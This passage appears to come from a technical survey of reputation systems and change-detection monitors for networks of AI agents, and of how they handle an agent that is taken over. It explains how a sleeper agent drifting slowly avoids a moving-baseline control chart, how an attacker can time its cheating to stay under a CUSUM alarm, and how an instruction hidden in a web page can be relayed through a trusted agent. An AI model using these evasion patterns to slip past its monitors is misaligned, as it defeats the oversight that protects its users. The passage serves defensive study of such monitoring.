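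A long history helps less against an agent that turns bad once and stays bad. The 15-interval experiment used weights of 0.1 for current behaviour and 0.9 for history, with the same weights for change as before. If the history is a plain average, an agent with a perfect record that starts failing at everything falls below 0.5 in its sixth bad interval. With five intervals of history and the earlier weights, it falls below 0.5 in its second. The setting with the highest measured cost for alternation therefore reacts more slowly to a takeover. That measure is also less relevant to a takeover, since the attacker did none of the work that built the reputation.

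Late evidence weakens TrustGuard too. It accepts a rating only with proof that the deal took place, and a trusted server settles disputes over these proofs. When the server was offline for periods equal to 30 per cent of the history length, the attackers' cost fell by about a third, because their bad deals took longer to be recorded.

### Adding other agents' reports

A client can add other agents' counts to its own. If it has seen three good outcomes and one bad one, and a colleague reports six good and two bad, the combined record is nine good and three bad. The combined record gives the same score as if the client had seen all 12 outcomes itself, provided the colleague is truthful, judges outcomes by the same standard, and received the same treatment from the agent.

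As with raw sums in EigenTrust, simple addition would reward liars for reporting huge numbers, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own record. Suppose that a client has seen *r*₁ good outcomes and *s*₁ bad ones from the reporter, which now reports *r*₂ good and *s*₂ bad outcomes with a third agent. The good outcomes count as

2*r*₁*r*₂ / [(*s*₁ + 2)(*r*₂ + *s*₂ + 2) + 2*r*₁]

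and the bad ones follow the same formula with *s*₂ in place of *r*₂ at the top. If the reporter has eight good outcomes and no bad ones, its report of ten good outcomes counts as four. If it has three good and three bad, the same report counts as 0.9. A reporter with no record counts for nothing.

The formula also limits how much a reporter can gain by exaggerating. The first reporter has earned eight good outcomes itself, so however many it claims in a report, they count as fewer than eight. A compromised agent with a long record has a much higher limit, so it can still give an accomplice a strong recommendation. Like EigenTrust, the method assumes that agents that do good work also give honest reports.

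Teacy and colleagues drop that assumption and judge reporters by whether their past reports proved accurate. TRAVOS sorts reports into five bands by the score each implies. If a reporter now implies a score of 0.9, the client counts how often jobs went well after that reporter's past reports in the band from 0.8 to 1. The client then uses a Beta distribution to estimate the probability that the true success rate after such reports also lies in that band. If 18 of 20 jobs went well, that probability is about 0.82. If only ten did, it is close to zero. For a reporter with no history, it is 0.2, because the band covers a fifth of the scale.

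The client uses this probability to discount the report, moving the mean and standard deviation of the reported curve towards those of the uniform prior. This reduces the weight of large reports the most. At an accuracy of 0.82, a report of 89 good outcomes and nine bad ones counts as about 18.5 good and three bad. The same report from an unknown reporter counts as about 0.9 good and 0.4 bad.

Teacy and colleagues simulated clients that estimated the reliability of 101 providers from the reports of 20 sources. They compared TRAVOS with a later version of the Beta Reputation System, which discards reports that differ too much from the average. When some or all of the sources lied, TRAVOS's errors were no larger than the Beta system's, and they shrank as clients gained experience of the sources. The Beta system did not learn from experience. It did slightly better than TRAVOS when every source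 was honest but inaccurate and clients had fewer than ten interactions with each source, probably because the random errors cancelled out.

Lying sources still did some damage. When all 20 sources lied, both systems did worse than a client that ignored the reports and guessed 0.5 for every provider. When half of them lied and clients had only ten past interactions with each source, combining reports with direct experience was for a time worse than using direct experience alone. This problem disappeared with 20 interactions per source.

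Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes agents do not change their behaviour, and call this assumption unsafe in many cases. A takeover would distort a client's assessment of the agents that had reported on the compromised agent, as well as of the compromised agent itself. Honest agents that recommended it before the takeover would look inaccurate when its next jobs failed, so the client would start to discount their reports on other agents.

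TrustGuard weights reporters by how closely their ratings match the client's own, using the similarity measure that EigenTrust++ later adopted. Srivatsa and colleagues found that even a small share of colluding attackers badly distorted the results when reporters were weighted by their trust scores instead, while similarity weighting stayed accurate when attackers were numerous.

A client can also refuse implausible reports. In Buchegger and Le Boudec's *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, each device keeps one rating of how others behave and a separate one of how far it trusts their reports. The device accepts a report if it is compatible with what the device already believes. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, a later mathematical study of this test, found that lying affects the ratings only past a sharp threshold.

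The test can also block honest warnings that an agent has turned bad. Suppose a client rates an agent at 0.95 and rejects any report that differs from its own rating by more than 0.5. An attacker takes over the agent, and another client, which has already suffered several failures, reports a score of 0.1. The first client rejects this warning as it would a false accusation. With γ at 0.9 and no extra penalty, it would have to suffer five failures itself before its rating fell far enough for it to accept the report. Buchegger and Le Boudec's separate trust rating lets a device also accept reports from peers it already trusts as reporters. The client would then accept the warning if it came from one of those peers, but it would also accept a false accusation from a trusted peer that an attacker had taken over.

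## Detecting that an agent has changed

A forgetting factor discards old evidence at the same rate whether or not the agent has changed. Other trust models use the outcomes to estimate whether the agent has changed, so that the client can set the old record aside only when a change seems likely.

### Agents with hidden states

A hidden Markov model describes an agent that moves between several states, each with its own chance of a good outcome. The client sees the outcomes but never the state. *HMM-based Trust Model*, by ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, gives an example with two states. Jobs go well 95 per cent of the time in the first state and 5 per cent of the time in the second. After each job, the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.1, and from the second to the first with probability 0.12.

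The client tracks the probability that the agent is in the good state. Before each job, it adjusts this probability for the chance that the agent has changed state, and after each outcome it applies Bayes' rule. After a long run of good outcomes, the predicted chance that the next job goes well is 0.86. One failure cuts it to 0.38, and a second cuts it to 0.18. A Beta score with γ at 0.9 would fall only from 0.92 to 0.83 after the first failure. The prediction recovers just as fast, rising to 0.69 if one good job follows the two failures.

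In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) used agents of this kind to find out when forgetting works. Their example agent had four states, in which it succeeded 100, 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. They varied its stability, the probability that it stays in the same state from one job to the next, and calculated the average squared gap between the Beta score and the agent's true chance of success.

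When stability was below 0.5, the best forgetting factor γ was close to 1, which means hardly forgetting at all. The agent changed so often that its long-run average predicted its next job better than its last few jobs did. Forgetting helped when the agent usually stayed in one state, but for agents with stability above 0.9, the error depended sharply on the value of γ. ElSalamouny and colleagues call the choice "highly sensitive and critical", and they found no method in the literature for making it. One earlier suggestion was to set γ to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of jobs over which behaviour stays constant, but it came with no way to estimate *m*.

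With a hidden-state model, the client doesn't have to choose γ. It chooses the number of states, and the standard Baum-Welch algorithm searches for the transition and success probabilities that make the recorded history most likely. *HMM-based Trust Model* compares a two-state model fitted this way with the Beta score on simulated four-state agents, using histories of 300 outcomes. The hidden-state model predicted better when the agents changed often. When they were stable, it beat the Beta score at most values of γ but did slightly worse than the Beta score at its best values. A client would struggle to find those values from the outcomes alone, so the hidden-state model is probably the safer choice.

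This hidden-state model is less useful against a takeover. If an agent has always been honest, its history contains no examples of the compromised state for the fitting procedure to learn from, so the client would have to specify that state by hand. The model also treats moves between states as random, whereas an attacker may deliberately wait for a valuable job before cheating. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) criticises another hidden-state trust model for leaving out agents that change deliberately.

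### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a simpler method in 1954 for quality control in industry. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, compares two fixed descriptions of the agent, one honest and one compromised. After each job, the client updates a running total *S*:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(probability of this outcome if compromised / probability if honest))

The logarithm is positive for outcomes that a compromised agent is more likely to produce than an uncompromised one, and negative for the rest. If the total falls below zero, the client resets it to zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the client raises an alarm.

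Suppose that an honest agent fails 5 per cent of its jobs and a compromised one fails 50 per cent. Each failure adds ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30, and each success subtracts 0.64, because ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.91, three failures in a row are just enough to raise the alarm. A mixed run takes longer:

| Job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | good | bad | good | bad | bad | good | bad |
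| Total *S* | 0 | 2.30 | 1.66 | 3.96 | 6.27 | 5.62 | 7.93 |

The first job leaves the total at zero, and so would 5,000 good jobs. This reset is the main difference from the scores in earlier sections. An agent cannot save up good jobs to offset later failures, so three failures in a row raise the alarm however long its good record is.

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) gives the general rule that a threshold of ln *N* keeps the average time to a false alarm at *N* observations or more. At the threshold used here, an honest agent will trigger an alarm at most once in 1,000 jobs on average. That is an upper limit, and with these failure rates the actual frequency is roughly once in 5,000 jobs.

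After an agent changes, the total rises by an average of 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83 per job. Dividing 6.91 by 0.83 gives a mean detection delay of about eight jobs, about four of which fail.

If the compromised agent fails only 10 per cent of its jobs and the client retunes the test to that rate, a failure adds only 0.69, a success subtracts 0.05, and the average rise is 0.021 per job. The delay grows to roughly 335 jobs, including about 33 failures, so the subtler attacker does about eight times as much harm before the alarm. If the client leaves the test tuned to a 50 per cent failure rate, the delay is even longer, about 450 jobs.

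An attacker that knows the settings can avoid the alarm by cheating on every fifth job. Each cheat adds 2.30 to the total, and the next four good jobs subtract 2.57, which is enough to return the total to zero. The attacker can continue forever while failing four times as often as an honest agent. A second test tuned to a 20 per cent failure rate would catch it on its ninth cheat, but running several tests at once makes false alarms more frequent unless the client raises the thresholds. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a test by Lorden and Pollak that instead estimates the new failure rate as it goes.

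### How fast any test can be

A client can always shorten the delay in detecting a change by accepting more false alarms. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013) write in *Quickest Change-Point Detection* that the desire for speed "causes one to be trigger-happy". Detection delays are therefore best compared between tests with the same false-alarm rate.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, measured each test by its average delay in the worst case, with the change coming at the least convenient moment after the least helpful history. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the lower bound that he derived. If a test's false alarms come at least *N* observations apart on average, then for large *N* its worst-case delay is at least about

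ln *N* / *D*

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two kinds of behaviour look. For an agent whose failure rate changes from *p*₀ to *p*₁,

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

*D* is the average rise per job from the example, which was 0.83 at a failure rate of 50 per cent and 0.021 at 10 per cent. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as an evidence budget. Each observation after the change supplies *D* units of evidence on average, and a test needs ln *N* units before it can stop without too many false alarms.

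Lorden showed that Page's test comes close to the bound when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter delay by Lorden's measure. The result assumes that the client knows both failure rates and that outcomes are independent. A client that has to guess the compromised rate will usually do worse.

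A score computed from outcomes cannot prevent an agent's first harmful act, because the score changes only after the act has happened and someone has reported it. Further harm follows unless that one act is enough evidence that the agent has changed.

Rare harm takes longest to detect when it looks like ordinary failure. The EigenTrust paper left open the case of a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. If honest peers fail 5 per cent of the time and clients record the viruses as ordinary failures, the attacker's failure rate is 6 per cent. *D* is then about 0.001, and the delay is about 7,000 downloads, including 70 viruses. If clients instead record viruses separately, and an honest peer passes one on by accident once in 100,000 uploads, a single virus adds ln(0.01/0.00001) = ln 1,000 to the total and raises the alarm by itself. Recording viruses separately can therefore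 speed up detection far more than improving the formula, provided that somebody checks for the virus.

Because the detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of *N*, a client can make false alarms much rarer without a proportionate increase in delay. A client that monitors 100 agents, each with one false alarm per 1,000 jobs, would get a false alarm about every ten rounds. Setting *N* to 100,000 for each agent brings the group's rate back to one per 1,000 rounds. This lengthens the delay from about 8 jobs to 14 for the 50 per cent attacker, and from 335 to almost 560 for the 10 per cent attacker.

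### Estimating when the last change happened

Page's test signals a change but doesn't give the agent a new score. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does both by estimating the "run length", the number of observations since the last change. With each job, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The client keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with the counts of good and bad outcomes in that run. Each new outcome raises the probability of the run lengths whose counts predicted it well.

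Suppose an agent has 50 good outcomes and no bad ones, and the client expects a change about once in 1,000 jobs. The client starts each new run with the uniform prior of the Beta score. After one failure, the probability that the agent has changed at some point is about 5 per cent. It rises to about 40 per cent after a second failure in a row and about 90 per cent after a third. The client's prediction is an average over all the run lengths, so after the third failure it depends mostly on the three failures and hardly at all on the 50 successes.

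With this method, the client has to guess how often agents change, but not how often a compromised agent fails. The method also takes more storage. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that the list of run lengths grows with every observation, and that Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the very unlikely ones. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that the calculation is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models. Here, though, an agent that changes enters a new, unknown state rather than one of a fixed set, which suits a takeover better.

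### Watching LLM agents step by step

Job outcomes are sparse evidence about an LLM agent, which may take dozens of steps before anyone can judge the result. Recent work therefore applies change detection to the steps themselves, which could be much faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* combines 33 measurements of each token (a small piece of text) that a model produces, and estimates *D* at about 3.5 per token when the model starts to state falsehoods. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound on delay is 1.3 tokens. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies Page's test to the text that goes into a model, looking for a sustained rise in how unpredictable each token is. Such a rise can reveal a passage that an attacker has added to a prompt.

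*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the most extensive test on whole agents, using 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey trained a small network on healthy runs to predict measurements of an agent's next step, including what the agent wrote and which tools it called. The monitor added up the prediction errors using CUSUM and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. Dubey set this threshold from other healthy runs, so the monitor needed no examples of failure.

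Dubey injected most of the failures, such as endless loops, strings of tool errors, corrupted data and a drifting goal. None was a full takeover, although a drifting goal is close to what an attacker would cause. The monitor detected between 66 and 86 per cent of goal changes in four of the five datasets that contained them. It detected at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, because the agent went on behaving normally with bad information.

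Short tasks left too little time for evidence to build up. In an outside collection, 61 per cent of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. At a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy runs, the monitor caught fewer than 5 per cent of these failures. It caught about half of those that continued for at least nine steps.

### False alarms after ordinary changes

Dubey's monitor also reacted to harmless changes. Dubey calibrated it on agents running the model Qwen 2.5, then applied it to agents doing the same tasks with the same tools on Llama 3.1. It raised alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. It scored a failing run higher than a healthy one only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised that figure to 88.5 per cent, so the old baseline had caused the problem. An owner who replaces an agent's model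 could therefore set off every partner's alarm without any attack.

Smaller changes, such as a higher temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, can also cause false alarms. When Dubey ran agents at a high temperature, the monitor flagged 36 per cent of healthy runs, even though its baseline came from runs at the same temperature. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that after a real change in the system, operators may have to suspend the old calibration and build a new one. Until the new one was ready, they would have no reliable baseline.

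New kinds of task cause similar problems. In the earlier CUSUM example, an honest agent that moves to harder work and fails 20 per cent of the time would set off an alarm after about 54 jobs on average. A detector may also be unable to represent the new work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector that counts how often an agent calls each tool seen in the detector's training data. If the agent uses only new tools, every count is zero, whether or not an attacker has hijacked it.

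When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. In one of Dubey's comparisons, the monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and flagged 17 per cent of healthy runs. If one run in 1,000 were compromised and the monitor caught those at the same rate, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. In the same comparison, simple checks that recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned caught 60 per cent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 54 per cent of failures with no false alarms. Such checks work only where someone can specify in advance what a correct answer must satisfy.

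### Learning or slow betrayal

An operator could let the baseline move with the agents, so that gradual learning does not count as a change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this with five LLM agents that questioned each other and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. At each round, Helm and colleagues reduced the whole group's answers to one number and raised an alarm when it moved too far from its usual range.

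A range fixed early in the run led to repeated false alarms during ordinary learning, while a range based on the latest 200 rounds largely avoided them. Helm and colleagues then made one agent a sleeper that began to give a useless stock reply after round 400, eventually 75 per cent of the time. The moving range produced clear alarms when the sleeper reached that rate within ten rounds. When the sleeper took 800 rounds, the range shifted as its behaviour changed, and the group's number mostly stayed inside the range. The honest agents' accuracy slowly fell and did not recover.

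Helm and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that enough sleepers acting slowly enough can shift a group by a set amount without noticeably raising the alarm rate. A CUSUM test whose baseline comes from recent data has the same weakness, while one with a fixed baseline again raises false alarms when agents learn. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. Their chart also monitors the group as a whole, so an alarm does not identify the agent responsible.

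*DriftGuard* (2026) tests how a particular stored memory affects an agent's current behaviour, so it does not rely on a historical baseline. It intervenes on the memory and checks whether the agent's next action changes in its choice of tool, the details passed to the tool or the order of the steps. It then measures the effect on security and on the task. This could expose a false note planted by an attacker, even if the agent's behaviour has drifted slowly for months. It would not reveal an attacker using stolen credentials to act in the agent's name, because that attacker does not need the agent's memory.

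## Propagating reputation among AI agents

A client that notices an agent has been compromised can stop using it at once, but the agent's other clients stay exposed until they find out. EigenTrust spreads this information by propagation, which repeatedly passes trust from raters to those they rate. Since 2025, several designers have adapted propagation to networks of AI agents, using calls, payments and reviews in place of file downloads. Their systems differ mainly in what they count as a sign of trust, and many of those signs do not change when an agent is compromised.

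### TrustFlow: a reputation for each subject

An agent that answers medical questions well may know little about tax, yet EigenTrust gives it one number for both. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) gives each agent a list of numbers instead. Seliuchenko works at Robutler, a company in this market, and tested the design without outside evaluators.

The simpler version of TrustFlow gives each agent a list of numbers, each of which is the agent's reputation in one named subject. In the fuller version, the list is an embedding, 384 numbers that together represent the meaning of text. A user's question has the same kind of embedding, so the system can find a suitable agent by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

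Reputation passes from an agent to the agents it calls:

*R*ⱼ ← *α* Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*R*ᵢ, *e*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *α*) *T*ⱼ + *C*ⱼ

Here *R*ᵢ is the caller's list, *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its calls that go to agent *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ represents the topic of those calls. Paid calls count three times as much as unpaid ones. *T*ⱼ is a starting reputation based on what agent *j* has published, and *C*ⱼ adds outside evidence such as the agent's standing on other platforms. The constant *α*, set to 0.85, corresponds to 1 − *a* in EigenTrust.

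The function *f* passes on only the part of the caller's reputation that fits the topic. Seliuchenko tried five versions. One of them, projection, passes on the component of the caller's reputation that lies in the direction of the topic. Suppose there are two subjects, and the caller has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in finance. Before weighting, a purely medical call passes on only the 0.9 in medicine, and a purely financial call passes on only the 0.1 in finance.

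When a call mixes topics, projection can pass on more reputation in a subject than the caller has. If a call about hospital budgets has a topic of 0.6 for medicine and 0.8 for finance, projection passes on 0.37 in medicine and 0.50 in finance, which is five times the caller's financial reputation. Squared gating, another version, multiplies each of the caller's numbers by the square of the matching topic number. In this example, it passes on 0.32 in medicine and only 0.06 in finance. In the main test, however, projection found agents in the right subject 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for squared gating.

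### Negative edges

TrustFlow's call weights depend on how often one agent calls another and whether the caller pays, but not on how the work turns out. A compromised agent therefore keeps its reputation as long as others still call it, unless somebody reports it.

Reports of spam, malice or harmful work create negative edges, links that subtract reputation. In each subject, the calculation becomes

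*R* ← *α*(*M*₊ᵀ*R* − *β* *M*₋ᵀ*R*) + (1 − *α*)*T* + *C*

*M*₊ is the table of call shares and *M*₋ is the table of reports, weighted by their severity and by the reporter's reputation. The constant *β* sets how strongly reports count. Seliuchenko proves that the scores settle if

*α*(1 + *β*) < 1

The argument extends the one for EigenTrust. In each round, the positive links preserve at most a fraction *α* of the gap between two lists of scores, and the negative links add at most a fraction *αβ* of it. The gap therefore shrinks if *α* + *αβ* is less than 1.

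This condition also limits how hard the network can punish an agent. With *α* at 0.85, *β* must stay below about 0.18, and Seliuchenko uses 0.15. At that value, if an agent's supporters call nobody else, its reporters have reported nobody else, and all have equal reputations, it takes seven reporters to cancel one supporter. Giving reports the same weight as calls would require an *α* below 0.5, and little reputation would then travel beyond an agent's immediate callers. Even with *β* at 0.15, the guarantee is much weaker than without negative edges, since cutting an error to a hundredth of its size could take 203 rounds instead of 29.

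In one experiment, severe reports against two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60 to 66 per cent and left legitimate agents' rankings unchanged. Reports backed by a cryptographically signed response carry six times the weight of others, which should make invented complaints less useful. An attacker who takes over a trusted agent could still file damaging reports, since the agent's reputation gives them weight.

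### Fifty agents and four attacks

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents, two of them malicious, across eight subjects. The network had 70 links with known topics and 612 "blind" links, whose content the system could not read. For a blind link, TrustFlow estimated the topic by averaging the two agents' profiles and gave the link less weight. For each of ten questions, Seliuchenko then measured precision, the share of the top five agents whose subject matched the question.

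| Attack | What the attackers did | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
| Sybil pair, different subject | Two finance agents called each other heavily and spammed five well-connected agents | 78% |
| Sybil pair, same subject | Two medical agents did the same to four medical agents | 74% |
| Laundering | A malicious agent called a clean intermediary, which called a well-connected agent | 78% |
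| Vote ring | Five finance agents called each other in a loop | 80% |

No attack lowered precision by more than four percentage points, but the test could hardly have measured small effects. It had ten questions with five places each, so each of the 50 places counted for two percentage points, and the worst attack made a net difference of two places.

Precision is also a poor measure of safety, because a malicious finance agent counts as a correct answer to a finance question. A ring that pushed its own members up the finance results could therefore raise precision, which may be what the vote ring did. Two malicious agents ranked only 39th and 42nd after making 148 blind calls, which is more reassuring, but these calls were unlikely to help them much because a call raises the reputation of the agent that receives it.

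Unlike those in MiniRep's debates, none of the attackers built up a good record before attacking. Seliuchenko acknowledges that TrustFlow "accumulates reputation statically" and suggests adding decay so that old interactions count for less. Without decay, an agent that turns malicious keeps the benefit of every call it has received.

### Usage, competence and payment

AgentRank-UC, which Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose, does include decay. It runs two calculations similar to PageRank. One follows how often agents call each other and gives a usage score *x*. The other also takes account of success, quality, speed, cost and risk, and gives a competence score *y*. The combined score is proportional to

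*x*ᵖ *y*¹⁻ᵖ

where *p*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usage. An agent needs both kinds of standing to do well, because a very low value of either pulls the product down.

Callers supply the outcomes in signed summaries, and the marketplace audits perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of them at random. In a simulation with 100 agents, Krishanamachari and Rajesh suddenly made a popular agent worse at its work. The agent lost rank fastest when old evidence had a half-life of four reporting periods, and more slowly when the half-life was eight or 16. The shortest half-life also made ranks less stable.

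Their Sybil test casts doubt on the value of counting usage. A ring of mediocre agents that frequently called each other received 14 to 17 per cent of the total score under usage alone, 11 or 12 per cent under the combined score, and 8 or 9 per cent under competence alone. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that some weight on usage helps when evidence about outcomes is sparse or noisy, but in this test it mostly helped the attackers.

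*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) presents TraceRank, which treats each payment as an endorsement. The payments are made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services one request at a time. Every address starts with a seed score based on outside evidence, such as trading history. A service's score is its seed plus a fixed fraction of the weighted average of its payers' scores, with larger and more recent payments counting for more. In the paper's example, a spam service attracts 10,000 new wallets that pay $1 each, while a background-check service earns $5,000 from 50 established traders. The new wallets have seeds of zero, so their payments add nothing to the spam service's score.

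The averaging has two side effects that Shi and Joo do not discuss. First, if the 50 traders each paid $100, an attacker could halve the reputation the background-check service receives from them by paying it $1 from each of 333 new wallets. Second, time decay cancels out when all of a service's payments age together, so a service that every client has abandoned keeps its score. Shi and Joo report no experiments. A payment shows only that a client expected good service, since a compromised service can take the money and then do harm.

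*Anduin* (2026), by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at the payments company Circle, tests payment-based scores on 66 million real x402 payments worth $6.1 million. The method starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds their other buyers, and rates the other providers those buyers use. The ratings use maximum flow, so an attacker's fake buyers count only if they spend real money with providers the buyer knows.

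For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, the best version of the flow-based score ranked that provider first about 23 per cent of the time. Counting the buyers that two providers shared did equally well, but an attacker could rank first for all 813 by spending $358. Doing the same against the flow-based score required $8,259, a fifth of what those buyers had spent altogether.

That cost depends on an explicit assumption that none of the buyer's known providers is compromised. If an attacker took over one of these trusted providers, the protection would fail, because the attacker could send money to it from false buyers and get the money back, losing only a fee of about 2 cents per payment.

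Seliuchenko describes OpenRank as decentralised infrastructure that runs EigenTrust and HITS, another link-ranking algorithm, on computers whose calculations others can verify. Like EigenTrust's score managers, this verification protects the calculation but not the ratings that go into it.

### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard that gives agents lasting identifiers, went live on the main network on 29 January 2026. Its reputation registry stores feedback, and others do most of the judging. Each record contains the reviewer's address, the agent's identifier, a number and up to two free-text tags, such as "uptime". A reviewer can link to a file with proof of payment but does not have to.

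The registry provides a plain average of ratings from reviewers the user selects, and leaves anything more sophisticated to outside services. It does not define what a rating means, check that the reviewer dealt with the agent, or assess which reviewers are credible. Its only check stops an agent's owner or operator from rating that agent, and an owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

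In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if the money that opened their accounts could be traced to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
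| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money does not prove a shared owner, since an exchange may fund many unrelated accounts. But Xiong and colleagues also found large groups of reviewers going through long lists of agents and giving the same scores and tags, which looks automated. At least 98.7 per cent of records on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

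The numbers are hard to combine. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag, while hundreds of records on Base used the same field for an agent's revenue. The registry accepts almost any number, so one record can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

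Honest clients would have much less influence if that agent were compromised. If each rated a failure at 0, the plain average would fall below 90 only after 171 failures. The registry's own average does not give recent feedback more weight, but an outside service could, because the blockchain shows when each record arrived.

An agent can also become untrustworthy after it is sold. An ERC-8004 identifier is a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback stays attached to it, so a buyer acquires a reputation someone else earned. Independent checks of the agent's work might expose the change, and the standard includes a third registry for such checks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits that registry because it had no meaningful content yet, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on a main network.

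### What decay does to propagated scores

The three-agent example, in which agent 3 starts to fail after 50 good outcomes with each partner, shows how much forgetting can help. Suppose agents 1 and 2 multiply their local trust value for a partner by a forgetting factor *γ* of 0.9 before adding each new outcome with that partner. Fifty good outcomes then give a value of 9.95 instead of 50, and the first failure reduces it to 0.9 × 9.95 − 1 = 7.95.

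| Failures with each partner | Local trust in agent 3, no decay | Global score, no decay | Local trust in agent 3, *γ* = 0.9 | Global score, *γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.286 | 9.95 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.284 | 7.95 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.279 | 4.54 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.275 | 1.78 | 0.108 |
| 7 | 43 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |

One failure now lowers the global score as much as ten did before. Agent 3's local trust value reaches zero after seven failures instead of 50. A longer record would not delay this, because the value cannot exceed 10. If agent 3 had vouched for a newcomer that nobody else trusted, the newcomer's score would reach zero at the same time. If agent 3 kept doing good work while vouching for bad agents, decay would not lower its score or theirs.

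Decay also makes a reputation easier to build. An agent needs only 22 good outcomes with a partner to reach 90 per cent of the maximum local trust value, so an attacker that loses its standing can soon earn it back.

If the network decays trust over time, honest agents that rarely work may lose reputation too. Suppose each local trust value starts at 10 and shrinks by a tenth every day, and agents 1 and 2 do one good job a day for each other but have no work for agent 3. After ten days, agent 3's score has fallen from 0.286 to 0.171, lower than after three failures in the table. If all three agents had been idle, their scores would have stayed the same, because EigenTrust uses shares and every value would have shrunk by the same proportion. Decaying trust after each outcome instead avoids penalising idleness, but it leaves an old record at full weight.

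Ramji and colleagues measured how the length of payment history affects recommendations. With 90 days of payments, their method could reach the provider a buyer chose next in 90.7 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent with 15 days. The top recommendation was right most often with 30 days of history (24.7 per cent) and least often with 15 (12.9 per cent).

The network must also recalculate scores often to benefit from decay, because a published score does not change between recalculations, however fast local trust values fall. Slow reports may be a bigger obstacle to this than computing power. Seliuchenko estimates that TrustFlow would take about five seconds on one processor core to score 100,000 agents, and that an update after small changes would need only two or three rounds. Krishanamachari and Rajesh, however, suggest hourly reports within a marketplace and daily reports across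 several marketplaces, and would accept reports up to two periods late.

### When a trusted agent passes on bad content

Even an accurate and current score can mislead an agent about a message, because it rates the sender, not the message. Suppose agent 2 asks an unfamiliar agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The summary includes the instruction, and agent 2 copies it into a report for agent 1. Agent 1 looks up agent 2, finds a good score and follows the instruction.

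Agent 2 is still honest, and nobody has stolen its credentials. Its good record fairly describes its own work but is a poor guide to text that came from elsewhere. If agent 1 later records a failure, it counts against agent 2, while the unfamiliar agent's score stays the same. Agent 1 may not even know that the unfamiliar agent was involved.

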